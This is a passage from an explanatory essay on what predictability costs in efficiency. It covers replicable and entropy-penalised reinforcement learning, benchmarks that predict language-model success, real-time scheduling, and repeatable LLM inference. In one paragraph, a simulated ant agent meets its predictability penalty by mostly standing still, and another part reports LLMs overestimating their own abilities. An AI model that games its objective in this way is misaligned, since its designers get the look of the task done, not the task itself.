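where E₁ and E₂ are the models' mean squared errors and E₀ is the error of a third model that averages their predictions. If the models predict 10 and 14 and the truth is 11, their squared errors are 1 and 9. The average prediction is 12, with a squared error of 1. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 9 − 2) = 16, which is indeed the square of the difference between 10 and 14.

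The identity implies that two models can disagree a lot only if averaging them would remove a lot of error. So if a designer has already removed most of the error that averaging could remove, the models will also mostly agree. Stacking combines the predictions of k models into one. The expected disagreement between two separately trained combinations is at most four times the error that doubling k would remove. If doubling k would reduce the mean squared error from 0.050 to 0.045, the expected disagreement is at most 0.02. Lower error and more stable predictions are "aligned" here, in the paper's word, because both give the designer a reason to keep adding models until doing so stops helping.

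This stability doesn't reduce accuracy, but it does require more computing. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Eaton and colleagues prove that there is some k no larger than 2^(1/α) at which doubling k reduces the error by at most α. With α = 0.01, the worst case is 2¹⁰⁰ models, far more than anyone could train. They expect real systems to do much better and recommend measuring the error on fresh data as k grows. They also point out that stable models can still be inaccurate. If almost all the available models are useless and one rare model is perfect, two small combinations will agree with each other and both have large errors.

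In *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) impose a stricter condition on agents that learn by trial and error. A training method is replicable if two runs with the same internal random numbers but different data produce exactly the same policy with high probability. They say that identical policies, not merely similar rewards, are "crucial for predictable and analyzable behavior".

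Their main tool is rounding. Suppose two training runs estimate the same quantity as 0.48 and 0.51. The method divides the number line into intervals of width 0.2, starting from a random point that both runs share, and replaces each estimate with the midpoint of its interval. The two results differ only if a boundary falls between 0.48 and 0.51. The probability of that is 0.03/0.2, or 15%. Rounding may also move each estimate by up to 0.1, which reduces accuracy. The designer can make disagreement rarer with wider intervals, which lose more accuracy, or with more data, which brings the two estimates closer before rounding.

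The theoretical data requirements are enormous. For an agent that has to explore its surroundings, the number of practice runs in the paper's guarantee grows with the 62nd power of the length of a run, so doubling the length multiplies the number by more than four quintillion. The researchers needed far less in practice, and got replicable results on a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart with a fraction of the available data. They also tried rounding in neural networks that played two Atari games. Rounding alone made separately trained networks choose the same action more often, but in Breakout the shared action was often a bad one. When the researchers combined rounding with regularisation, a common way of keeping a model's numbers small, the networks still chose the same action more often, and their scores were within the normal variation of the unconstrained method. Fifteen runs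 on two games can't rule out a small loss in score, but they make a large one unlikely in those games.

The paper also cites work by Hopkins and colleagues that achieves replicability with little or no extra data when an agent's situations and actions are few enough to list in a table. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relaxes the condition, so that training only has to produce one of a short list of results with high probability, and reports that this needs close to the minimum possible amount of data. These results suggest that the extra data needed depends heavily on the problem and on how strictly the designer defines replicability.

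A replicable training method would help a hospital that retrains its robot every month, because the staff wouldn't have to learn new habits each time. The guarantee assumes that the new data comes from the same conditions as the old, so it doesn't cover what happens when the hospital opens a new wing. Replicability also doesn't make the policy simple, because two training runs could produce the same confusing route plan.

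### From privacy and fairness to autonomous systems

Kearns and Roth don't define predictable behaviour or calculate how much efficiency is lost by requiring it. In their 2020 summary, they list explainability, accountability and AI safety among the goals that still need a convincing definition. Applying their argument to the actions of a robot or a software agent is therefore an inference, though the parts of it that rest only on the logic of optimisation, such as corner solutions and the Pareto frontier, carry over easily.

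The definitions are harder to carry over to predictability. Differential privacy holds regardless of what an observer knows, so a mathematician can prove it from the publishing procedure alone. Predictability depends on the observer, so no proof about a robot's software can establish that a nurse will foresee where it is going. An engineer can prove that the robot always uses the middle corridor, but this is a proxy for the nurse's foresight, as arrests are a proxy for crime. Someone still has to check on the ward that nurses can foresee where the robot is going when it keeps to that corridor.

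Stating the constraint may be the hardest step. In Amazon Science's *Scientific frontiers of agentic AI*, Kearns compares the permissions needed by software assistants that act for a person with his own habits about locking doors. He locks his house when he leaves, unless he is only watering the plants, and sometimes leaves his office open with valuables inside because he trusts the people on his floor. He follows these rules without thinking and finds them difficult to put into words. He says that good formal languages for such rules already exist, and that the problem is helping people use them to express what they want.

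Even a well-stated constraint covers only what it states. Kearns warns in the podcast that a lending model with equal false rejection rates for black and white applicants may still discriminate against women, and that the optimiser will select such a model if it scores better. He describes a similar limit in differential privacy, which protects individuals but would not have hidden a secret American base in Afghanistan that soldiers revealed by jogging around it with fitness trackers. Likewise, if a hospital fixes its robot's corridor but still rewards only speed, the staff will know the robot's route, but it may surprise them by taking corners faster or setting off at odd moments.

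Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, show that the mixture of policies their method produces can meet a constraint on average and still break it in practice. Suppose each neighbourhood must receive at least 6 units of disaster relief. If one policy gives a neighbourhood 2 units and another gives it 10, choosing between them by a coin toss meets the requirement on average but leaves the neighbourhood 4 units short half the time. The paper's remedy is to count every shortfall and not let surpluses offset it. A hospital that requires its robot to keep to the posted route "on average" needs the same remedy if staff have to rely on the robot every day.

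A system can also satisfy constraints on broad groups but fail where those groups overlap. For example, a robot could keep to its posted route on 90% of trips to each ward and 90% of trips in each shift, but still be unreliable on night trips to one ward, if those trips are few. With 20 yes-or-no ways of classifying people or trips, there are more than a million combinations, too many for a designer to check individually. Eaton and colleagues instead repeatedly search for the group that the current policy serves worst, give that group's reward more weight, and train the agent again.

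## Putting a price on unpredictable behaviour

To compare designs as Kearns and Roth do, an engineer needs one number for how well each design does its job and another for how far it has the property someone wants to require. For a hospital's delivery robot, these could be the average minutes per delivery and the entropy of its route in bits.

Take three versions of the robot, with invented figures. The fastest version checks the traffic before each trip and takes the clearest corridor. It averages 8 minutes and uses the three corridors on 50%, 25% and 25% of trips. A compromise version keeps to the middle corridor unless it is badly congested, and then takes the left one. It averages 8.6 minutes and uses the two corridors on 75% and 25% of trips. The fixed version always takes the middle corridor and averages 10 minutes. If one trip's route gives no clue to the next, the entropies per trip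 are

fastest: −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25) = 1.5 bits

compromise: −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25) = 0.81 bits

fixed: 0 bits.

Suppose the fastest robot uses the middle corridor on half its trips. A nurse trying to find out its route through yes-or-no questions would first ask, "Is it the middle corridor?" She would need only that question on half the trips and one more on the other half, so she would ask 1.5 questions on average.

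The price of predictability is the efficiency lost by choosing a more predictable design over the most efficient one available. Here, the compromise adds 0.6 minutes per trip and the fixed route adds 2 minutes. Removing the first 0.69 bits of uncertainty adds 0.87 minutes per bit. Removing the other 0.81 bits adds twice as much, at 1.73 minutes per bit.

The hospital can turn this into a single score by minimising

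minutes + k × bits

where k is the number of minutes per trip that it would give up to remove one bit.

| Version | Minutes | Bits | Score at k = 0.5 | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 8 | 1.5 | **8.75** | 9.50 | 11.00 |
| Compromise | 8.6 | 0.81 | 9.01 | **9.41** | 10.22 |
| Fixed | 10 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | **10.00** |

As k rises, the best choice changes from the fastest version to the compromise at about 0.87, and from the compromise to the fixed route at about 1.73, which are the same two prices per bit. The hospital therefore only needs to know which of the three ranges k falls in.

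The hospital could estimate k by timing its staff. Suppose that switching from the fastest version to the compromise saves staff in the corridors a total of one minute per trip, and that the hospital values their time as highly as delivery time. Removing 0.69 bits is then worth one minute, so k is about 1.45 minutes per bit, which favours the compromise. This estimate assumes that every bit is worth the same, which may be wrong if staff get most of the benefit only when they can be certain of the route.

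### Penalties and caps

The hospital could set a cap on uncertainty instead of a penalty, then choose the fastest version that meets it. It would choose the compromise with a cap of 1 bit per trip, and the fixed route with a cap of 0.5 bits.

The two methods can lead to different choices when conditions change. With either a k of 2 or a cap of 0.5 bits, the hospital starts with the fixed route. Suppose worse midday congestion then raises the fixed version's average to 11 minutes, while the compromise stays at 8.6 because it already avoids the middle corridor at those times. Under the penalty, the compromise now has the lower total, 10.22 against 11, so the robot switches and the staff lose the route they had learned. Under the cap, the robot would keep to the middle corridor even if deliveries took half an hour.

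A penalty can also exclude a reasonable design. If the compromise took 9.2 minutes instead of 8.6, it would still be on the Pareto frontier, because neither of the other versions would be both faster and more predictable. But it would need a k above 1.74 to beat the fastest version and a k below 0.99 to beat the fixed one, so no value of k would select it, although a cap of 1 bit would.

A cap on average uncertainty would let predictable routes at night offset unpredictable ones at midday, when the corridors are full, so the hospital should set a separate cap on uncertainty for midday trips.

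### Building the penalty into training

A hospital can list three delivery policies and score each one, but an agent that learns by trial and error has far too many possible policies to list. Jarne Ornia and colleagues put the penalty into the training itself, in a method they call Predictability-Aware Reinforcement Learning. It looks for the policy that maximises

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …] − k × h

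where the first part is the usual expected reward and h is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty per step about the agent's next state.

The entropy rate describes a whole policy over a long run, but training needs a signal at each step. One solution begins by treating the entropy rate as an average of penalties, one for each state the agent passes through, where each penalty is the uncertainty about the next state given the present one. Reinforcement learning already has methods for minimising an average penalty, but they require the penalty to depend only on the state and the action. This penalty also depends on how the agent randomises among its actions, which changes throughout training.

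Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore use a substitute, which they call the surrogate entropy:

s(x, u) = −Σ P(y | x, u) log P(y | x, u)

Here P(y | x, u) is the probability that the agent ends up in state y after taking action u in state x, and the sum runs over every possible y. The surrogate measures how uncertain the result of an action is once the agent has chosen it. It is high when a robot steps onto ice, because the robot might slip, and low when it steps onto dry floor.

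The surrogate leaves out uncertainty about which action the agent will choose, so its average never exceeds the true entropy rate. The two are equal for a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. By a standard theorem, some deterministic policy has the lowest average surrogate of any policy. If that value is m, this policy's true entropy rate is also m. Every other policy has a true entropy rate of at least m, because its average surrogate is at least m. So no policy, random or not, is more predictable by this measure than the best deterministic one, which an agent can find by minimising the surrogate.

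This proof concerns an agent that minimises entropy alone. Training on a mixture of reward and entropy usually ends at a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best policy overall. Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that small changes might still improve such a policy if the true entropy rate replaced the surrogate. For example, suppose a robot tosses a coin to choose between two equally fast corridors. If each corridor always leads where it should, the surrogate is zero, although an observer faces 1 bit of uncertainty on every trip. Jarne Ornia and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the agent can still try different actions while it learns.

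The measure also assumes an observer who sees everything the agent sees. Suppose the hospital robot's state includes its traffic readings, and its choice of corridor doesn't affect the traffic. Given the readings, the route is certain for all three versions, and the next readings are equally uncertain. The fastest version would then get the same penalty as the fixed one. To help a nurse who can't see the readings, the hospital would have to penalise the entropy of the route alone, as in the worked example.

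The agent doesn't know the probabilities in the formula, so it has to learn them. A neural network learns to predict the average next state from the present state and the action. Large prediction errors mean the next state is hard to foresee, so the method converts the squared error into an estimate of entropy. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a small error in the learned probabilities causes only a small error in the entropy. For example, if there are 100 possible states and the model gets the probability of any event wrong by at most one percentage point, the entropy estimate is off by at most about 0.15 bits.

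The conversion assumes that the possible next states follow a bell curve around their average, which the paper calls a strong assumption. It fails for a person who always steps either left or right around a robot, because the average prediction is that the person walks straight into the robot.

In each training cycle, the agent acts for a while, the network learns from what happened, and the method estimates how each action affected later reward and uncertainty. It then adjusts the policy to favour actions that lead to more reward and less uncertainty, with k setting the balance between the two.

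### What the penalty did in simulation

Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared their agents with agents trained by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps. In one task, an agent had to cross a grid among moving obstacles. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. It could first flip a switch to stop the obstacles, but this reduced the reward for reaching the goal to 0.95. The ordinary agents tended to leave the obstacles moving and dodge them, while the penalised agents consistently used the switch. Using the switch may not lower the average reward, because an agent that dodges and collides on more than 2.5% of its attempts earns less than 0.95 on average.

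In another task, a large part of the floor was slippery, and an agent that entered it had a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction. The penalised agents repeatedly took the dry path around it. In both tasks they earned nearly as much reward as the ordinary agents and had much lower entropy rates.

The loss in reward was sometimes much larger when the agents controlled simulated walking bodies. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the entropy rate for three bodies when the trained agents acted without randomising.

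| Weight k | Two-legged walker | Four-legged "ant" | "Half-cheetah" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 3,145 (0.74) | 3,014 (0.52) | 5,192 (0.82) |
| 0.05 | 3,414 (−0.16) | 3,185 (0.27) | 5,116 (0.27) |
| 0.1 | 2,279 (−0.20) | 2,634 (−0.41) | 5,342 (0.11) |
| 0.25 | 1,794 (−1.51) | 1,612 (−4.77) | 5,687 (−0.37) |
| 0.5 | 1,212 (−1.98) | 1,218 (−6.44) | 4,463 (−0.97) |

The entropy of a continuous quantity such as speed can fall below zero, so only the differences between these figures matter. At the highest weight, the walker and the ant lost about 60% of their reward and the half-cheetah lost 14%. Results varied widely between runs, so the small gains at a weight of 0.05 may be due to chance, but the losses of 60% are probably real. An engineer who has measured how much reward one machine loses by being more predictable therefore can't assume that another will lose a similar share, even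 with the same training method and the same k.

The ant's results also show how an agent can satisfy the penalty by doing very little. At the highest penalty weight, the ant lasted an average of 986 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 808 under PPO, but its reward per step fell from about 3.7 to 1.2. That suggests it mostly stayed upright without travelling far. Jarne Ornia and colleagues warn that agents can lower their entropy by staying in a small set of states, though they think the noisy estimates early in training make this less likely.

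In a further experiment, DDPG, a method whose policies are always deterministic, had the highest entropy rate of any method tested on the ant and the half-cheetah. An ordinary deterministic policy can therefore be very hard to predict, even though the best one may be as predictable as possible. Because the simulator's physics are also deterministic, these entropy figures reflect how hard the movement was for the learned network to predict.

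The same experiment also compared the penalty with RPC, an earlier method that is close to a cap because it limits how many bits of information an agent may use to make its decisions. On the half-cheetah, agents with a limit of 5 bits earned about 6,000, while agents with an entropy penalty of k = 1 earned about 11,100 and were also more predictable. On a one-legged hopper, agents with a limit of 2 bits earned 2,667, and agents with the same penalty earned 1,557. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the comparison qualitative, because RPC limits the complexity of decisions and doesn't directly limit the entropy rate. The comparison doesn't settle whether penalties or caps work better.

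#### Highway and roundabout

A highway simulation rewarded the agent for keeping to a desired speed and penalised it for collisions. With k = 1, the agent's average speed was 5.05, about 10% lower than the PPO baseline's 5.62. Its entropy rate was also lower, at −1.51 compared with −0.88. Its episodes, which end early if the car crashes, lasted 29.6 steps, compared with 24.4 for the baseline. Jarne Ornia and colleagues attribute the change to the agent learning to avoid risky overtaking.

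The agent earned less reward per step but more in total, because it kept driving for longer. Multiplying average speed by average episode length suggests it also travelled about 9% further per episode. So predictability reduces efficiency if efficiency means speed, but not if it means the reward for a whole episode.

A penalty can't raise the highest total reward that any policy could earn, so the increase must mean that ordinary training had settled on a policy that earned less than the maximum, perhaps partly because training gives later rewards less weight. A better-trained baseline might have learned to avoid the risky overtaking without any penalty for unpredictability, so the experiment doesn't show that cars can generally drive predictably without losing reward.

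In a simulated roundabout, the penalty had the opposite effect on speed. The strongly penalised agent sped through, which got it out of the uncertain area sooner. An invented calculation shows why this can pay. Suppose that each second in the roundabout adds 2 bits of uncertainty and each second on the road beyond it adds 0.2. Over 20 seconds, a car that takes 10 seconds to cross averages

(10 × 2 + 10 × 0.2) / 20 = 1.1 bits per second.

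A car that crosses in 5 seconds averages 0.65. Driving twice as fast among other vehicles has reduced the second car's entropy rate by 41%.

Behaviour with low entropy can therefore still be unsafe or unexpected. Other drivers probably expect a car to slow down at a roundabout, so a car that always races through will surprise them the first time they see it. A designer can address this separately, for instance with a speed limit in the roundabout or a penalty for departing from what drivers expect.

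### Scoring language models on accuracy and predictability

Few users need to predict a language model's exact words, so the most useful prediction is usually whether its answer will be right. PredictaBoard, a benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues, scores a model together with a separate predictor that estimates the model's chance of success on each question.

The predictor may examine the question and the model's internal activity as the model reads it, but not the model's answer. This saves the expense of having the model answer questions it will get wrong, and prevents a persuasive wrong answer from misleading the predictor. The benchmark includes models' results on 11,383 exam questions, divided into sets for training and testing predictors. It also has 5,761 problems from a different collection, to test whether a predictor still works on unfamiliar material.

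The scoring starts by accepting every question, then rejects those with the lowest predicted chance of success, a few at a time. The model's accuracy on the remaining questions at each stage forms an accuracy-rejection curve. A user chooses the highest error rate they can tolerate, and the model's score is the largest share of questions that can be accepted without exceeding it. Pacchiardi and colleagues report this share, the "predictably valid region", for error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%.

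Suppose two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions. Model A gets 71 right, and its predictor sorts the questions into 40 easy ones (39 right), 30 medium ones (23 right) and 30 hard ones (9 right). Model B gets only 50 right, but its predictor identifies exactly which ones.

| Highest tolerable error rate | Questions A can accept | Questions B can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 50 |
| 10% | 40 | 50 |
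| 5% | 40 | 50 |

Across the easy and medium groups, A makes 8 errors in 70 questions, or 11.4%. That is acceptable at a tolerance of 20% but not at 10%, where A has to drop the whole medium group and falls behind B. The benchmark can also combine the results for all tolerances into one number, the area under the curve, but a user who knows their tolerance learns more from the row for it.

The tolerance caps errors, but a user who can put a price on errors can use a penalty instead. Suppose that a wrong answer costs $50 and that a person can always answer a rejected question correctly for $5. The cheapest way to use A is to accept only the easy group, which costs 60 × $5 for the person and $50 for one error, or $350. B costs 50 × $5, or $250, so the less accurate model is the better choice. If the person charges $30 per question, the cheapest way to use A is to accept the medium group as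 well, which costs $1,300, while B costs $1,500. The two models cost the same when the person charges $20, and the more accurate model is cheaper at any higher rate.

This calculation needs reliable probabilities, and models often overestimate their own chances of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. All the models were overconfident. Newer Claude models tended to be less so, but the other two families showed no such trend. The experiment excluded step-by-step reasoning because a model could use it to solve the task before giving its estimate. In the example above, an overconfident model would accept too many questions, and each additional error would cost $50.

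People's forecasts aren't an easy substitute. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite research in which people who had already used a model overestimated its later performance, especially with larger models and high stakes. They also cite a finding that people's predictions become less reliable as models become more capable. A more accurate model may therefore be harder for its users to supervise.

Other research looks for better signals. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that simple linear predictors, trained on models' internal activity before they produced any output, could estimate their chance of solving mathematics and programming problems. The researchers used these predictors to send each problem to the model most likely to solve it. PredictaBoard's rules allow this kind of predictor. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that a model's reports of how much effort a question would take,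 and how able it was to answer, predicted correctness better than its stated confidence, especially for open-source models and harder tasks. Both results suggest that some failures that look random to a basic predictor follow a pattern, so a user may be able to make a model more predictable without retraining it or losing accuracy.

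## Guaranteed timing and repeatable output in computing

Engineers who build computers for aircraft and cars have long given up some efficiency, mostly in processor time, for predictability. Consider two hypothetical brake controllers. The first usually responds to the pedal in 1 millisecond (ms), but takes 200 ms on one press in 10,000. The second always takes 10 ms. The first is almost ten times faster on average, but its slow response could come in an emergency. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 6 metres in 200 ms, compared with 0.3 metres in 10 ms, so an engineer would choose the second controller. Real-time engineers also care about jitter, which Fonseca and colleagues define as the difference between the longest and shortest response times.

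To guarantee a deadline, an engineer needs a worst-case execution time, which is an upper bound on how long software can take to run on given hardware. Nobody can try every combination of inputs and hardware states, so the engineer usually has to use a bound higher than the true maximum.

### Reserving time that a task rarely uses

Suppose a task runs every 20 ms and takes 2 ms on average, but the engineer can only prove that it never takes more than 10 ms. Guaranteeing that it finishes on time means reserving half the processor for it, although it uses only a tenth on average. Two such tasks reserve the whole processor but leave it idle 80% of the time on average. If the engineer could prove a bound of 5 ms, four tasks would fit without any of them running faster.

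In *What is predictability for real-time systems?*, Stankovic and Ramamritham describe a system with 100 repeating tasks, all with hard deadlines, of which only 25 are critical. Its designers treat all 100 as critical and build a fixed schedule from the tasks' worst-case times. Every task meets its deadline if nothing fails and those times are correct, but the system is completely inflexible. If the tasks were all alike, reserving time for only the 25 critical ones would cut the reserved time by three quarters. For complex systems, Stankovic and Ramamritham recommend guaranteeing the critical tasks and setting statistical targets for the rest, such as requiring 97% of the noncritical tasks with hard deadlines to finish on time.

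Engineers can guarantee deadlines without a fixed timetable. Under rate-monotonic scheduling, the processor always runs whichever waiting task repeats most often. If the tasks never need more than 69% of the processor's time in total, they will all meet their deadlines. An engineer relying on this test alone can't promise the remaining 31% to tasks with hard deadlines, but can use it for other work.

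Stankovic and Ramamritham also suggest guaranteeing only a fallback. Suppose a robot has 100 ms to plan its next movement, and nobody can find a useful bound on the planning time. If the robot can always stop safely within 10 ms, the designer can let the planner run for 90 ms and then stop the robot if there is no plan. Only the stop needs a timing guarantee. This works for a warehouse robot, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its critical tasks still need guarantees.

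### Why faster hardware can have a worse bound

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose a program reads from memory 10,000 times. Without a cache, each read takes 100 nanoseconds (ns), so the reads always take 1 ms in total. With a cache, a read takes 2 ns if the data is there and 102 ns if it isn't.

| Design | Time for 10,000 reads |
|---|---|
| No cache | 1.00 ms |
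| Cache, with 95% of reads finding their data there | 0.07 ms |
| Cache, if the engineer can prove that 80% of reads will | at most 0.22 ms |
| Cache, if the engineer can't prove that any will | at most 1.02 ms |

The cache makes the program about 14 times faster in normal use. But an engineer who can't prove what the cache will contain has to reserve slightly more time for the program than if there were no cache. That helps explain why the designers in Stankovic and Ramamritham's example remove the caches from their system, which makes the worst-case times easier to calculate.

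Processor features other than caches also make timing hard to predict. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* notes that all modern microprocessors use features that make the time for one instruction depend on what the processor did before it. An engineer therefore can't find a program's worst-case execution time bound by timing each instruction separately and adding the results.

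A job that finishes early can make another job late. Suppose a processor finishes each job before starting another, and always picks the waiting job with the earliest deadline. Job A is ready at 0 ms, takes up to 5 ms and is due at 8 ms. Job B is also ready at 0 ms, takes 6 ms and is due at 20 ms. Job C arrives at 4 ms, takes 4 ms and is due at 10 ms. If A takes the full 5 ms, C runs next and finishes at 9 ms, then B finishes at 15 ms, and all three are on time. If A takes only 3 ms, C hasn't arrived yet, so the processor starts B. C has to wait until 9 ms and finishes at 13 ms, which is 3 ms late. The designer can prevent this by leaving the processor idle until A's full 5 ms have passed.

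### When extra cores add no guaranteed capacity

Most modern processors have several cores, each of which can run its own program. The cores usually share some memory and the connections to it, so a program on one core can slow down a program on another.

On a hypothetical four-core processor, a task takes at most 10 ms when it runs alone. When the other three cores are also using the memory, the engineer can only prove a bound of 40 ms. The engineer can then guarantee that the four cores will finish four tasks every 40 ms, the same number as a single core running alone. The four cores would usually finish much more work than that, but the engineer can't guarantee it.

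Kim, Ward and colleagues report in *Attacking the One-Out-Of-m Multicore Problem* that in fields such as avionics it has become common practice to turn off all but one of a processor's cores to make its timing predictable. They call this the "one-out-of-m" problem, where m is the number of cores. On a four-core processor, turning off all but one leaves three quarters of the cores unused.

Aviation regulators do allow more than one active core. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sets out one acceptable way to show that such a system is safe in EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), and the American regulator followed with FAA's *AC 20-193* (2024). The European guidance applies when two or more cores are active and at least one program or the hardware falls into one of the three most demanding of five safety levels. It asks the manufacturer to

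- identify every "interference channel", meaning any property of the hardware or software through which programs could disturb each other,
- verify that the chosen remedy for each harmful channel works, and
- verify that the programs' combined demands never exceed the available resources, even in the worst case.

The guidance also assumes that each program stays on the core where it started. Moving programs between cores during operation could make better use of idle cores, but a manufacturer that wants to do this has to show that the behaviour remains deterministic. EASA warns that energy-saving features that change a core's speed may be undesirable where safety-critical software runs. Manufacturers who follow this guidance may therefore lose some flexibility and energy savings as well as processing capacity.

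Written guidance hasn't made it easy to get multi-core processors approved for aerospace use. Sharp, Standish and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* that these processors are everywhere in modern electronics but still present challenges in aerospace.

Engineers can reduce interference by dividing up the hardware. Kim and colleagues worked with a four-core processor whose cores share a 1-megabyte cache. Their system can reserve parts of the cache and main memory for particular groups of tasks, so that one group can't push out another's data. This tightens the bound but leaves each group less cache, which can slow its tasks on average. Kim and colleagues point out that highly critical tasks may tolerate a smaller cache well because the engineer has already reserved plenty of time for them. Less critical tasks may do better with a shared cache,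 since their average speed matters more.

### Lending the idle time to less important tasks

*Mixed-Criticality Real-Time Scheduling for Multicore Systems* (Mollison, Erickson and colleagues, 2010) treats the gap between worst-case predictions and actual running times as slack that less critical work can use. The approach builds on Vestal's 2007 proposal to make less pessimistic assumptions about running times when checking the deadlines of less critical tasks.

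Suppose the task with the 10 ms bound and 2 ms average controls the brakes, and the engineer wants to add a navigation display to the same processor. The display also updates every 20 ms, and each update takes 12 ms on average and 18 ms at most. If both tasks need a full guarantee, they require 28 ms of processor time in every 20 ms, so the car needs a second processor.

With mixed-criticality scheduling, the brake task always runs first, and the engineer checks the brakes and the display separately. The brake check uses only the brake task's worst-case time, which is 10 ms of the 20 available. The display check uses average times for both tasks, which add up to 14 ms. Both checks succeed, so one processor is enough. The brakes are still guaranteed to finish on time, and the display can use any reserved time they don't need. If the brake task ever takes its full 10 ms, a typical display update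 finishes 2 ms late, which the driver won't notice.

Kim and colleagues simulated this approach on a large scale, using data from programs running on their four-core processor. They found that combining hardware partitioning with scheduling by criticality could be much more effective than either alone.

The benefit depends on having enough work of lower importance to fill the gaps. Kim and colleagues designed their system in consultation with people in the avionics industry, and expected the most critical tasks to be simple ones that need little processor time. Burns and Wellings (1991), however, wrote in *Criticality and utility in the next generation*, a reply to Stankovic and Ramamritham, that many future systems would consist mainly of crucial computations. They asked how to get more value from the guaranteed tasks. For example, a navigation task could calculate a rough position within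 its guaranteed time and use any remaining time to refine it.

These guarantees also hold only if no task exceeds its assumed worst-case time. Kim and colleagues didn't prove these times, because tools for doing so on multi-core processors weren't mature enough. Instead, they used the longest time they measured for each task and added a safety margin for the most critical ones. They say engineers often use measurements in practice too. A task could still exceed its assumed time in a situation nobody tested.

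### Why a language model can answer the same prompt differently

With a guaranteed deadline, people know when a result will arrive. Users of language models often want a different guarantee, that the same prompt will always give the same answer.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually picks among the high-scoring ones at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes this randomness by making the software always pick the highest-scoring token. In practice, the same prompt still often produces different outputs, though in theory it should produce the same one every time.

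Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round as they add, and the result of a long addition can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000 and seven 4s. If it works from left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Each further 4 is lost in the same way, so the total is 1,000. If it instead splits the eight numbers into two halves, the first half adds up to 1,000 and the second to 16, for a total of 1,016, which rounds to 1,020. The exact answer is 1,028.

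If this total is one token's score and another token scores 1,010, the other token ranks higher with the first method and lower with the second. Real models keep more digits, so the errors are much smaller and the order of addition matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. But each token affects all the later ones, so one different choice may make the rest of the answer quite different.

Other people's requests change the order of addition. A company that runs a language model processes many users' requests together in a batch, which is much more efficient than handling them one by one. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how batch size affects a sum. With only one request in a batch, there isn't enough work to keep the graphics processor (GPU) busy, so the software splits each sum between several of its processing units. When the batch contains many requests, the software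 gives each unit a whole sum. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores at quiet and busy times.

In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argued that a language model's output can vary between identical requests because it depends on the other requests processed in the same batch. Many engineers had blamed processing units for finishing their work in an unpredictable order. The paper pointed out that a GPU that multiplies the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time. Someone who knew every request in the batch could in principle reproduce the output, but an individual user can't see the other requests, so to them the output seems to vary at random.

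Batch size is the main cause of differing answers, but not the only one. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompt to a model several times with no other requests in the batch, and still got different answers on one type of GPU. In one case, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which let another token overtake it. They traced the problem to a standard software component, and the answers became identical when they turned it off.

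### What repeatable answers cost

Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting the model's basic calculations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. To test this, the researchers gave a large model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Without the fix, they got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, which led up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With the fix, all 1,000 answers were identical.

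In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the ordinary software. The researchers said they hadn't put much effort into making it faster.

Popular programs for running language models have since adopted this approach, and other researchers have measured how much it slows them down. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that the repeatable mode of one such program, SGLang, processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large jobs. Individual users could face a much larger slowdown, because requests queue up when the system is slower. The median response time rose from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds with 12 requests arriving per second, and from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds with 18. Zhao and colleagues tested larger models and found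 that the amount of work done per second fell by up to 74%.

Better engineering may remove some of this loss. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its repeatable calculations increased response time by only about 1.8%. But Zhao and colleagues argue that part of the loss is unavoidable if the calculation has to be the same for every batch size. Splitting a sum is faster for small batches and wasteful for large ones, so any single rule will be slow for one of them.

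Their own system avoids this by reading each prompt separately, then generating the answers in batches of a fixed size, with dummy requests filling any empty places. In one test, a step of generating text took 19.4 ms ordinarily, 32.6 ms with the fixed batches, and 88.4 ms with calculations that work the same way for every batch size. Like the reserved time in a brake controller, the dummy requests use up capacity so that the result doesn't depend on how busy the computer is.

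Qi and colleagues also fix the batch size, but they read several prompts together, with a fixed amount of space for each. They report that responses take less than 1% longer than with ordinary batches. In their tests, a system modelled on Zhao and colleagues' design took more than three times as long as ordinary batches. Each group found its own method best, and the two groups used different models and workloads, so independent tests would be more reliable.

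#### Paying only for the requests that need it

In SGLang's repeatable mode, a single request can slow down all the others in its batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower calculations, and throughput fell to about 415 tokens per second. Treating all 100 tasks as critical when only 25 are wastes capacity in the same way.

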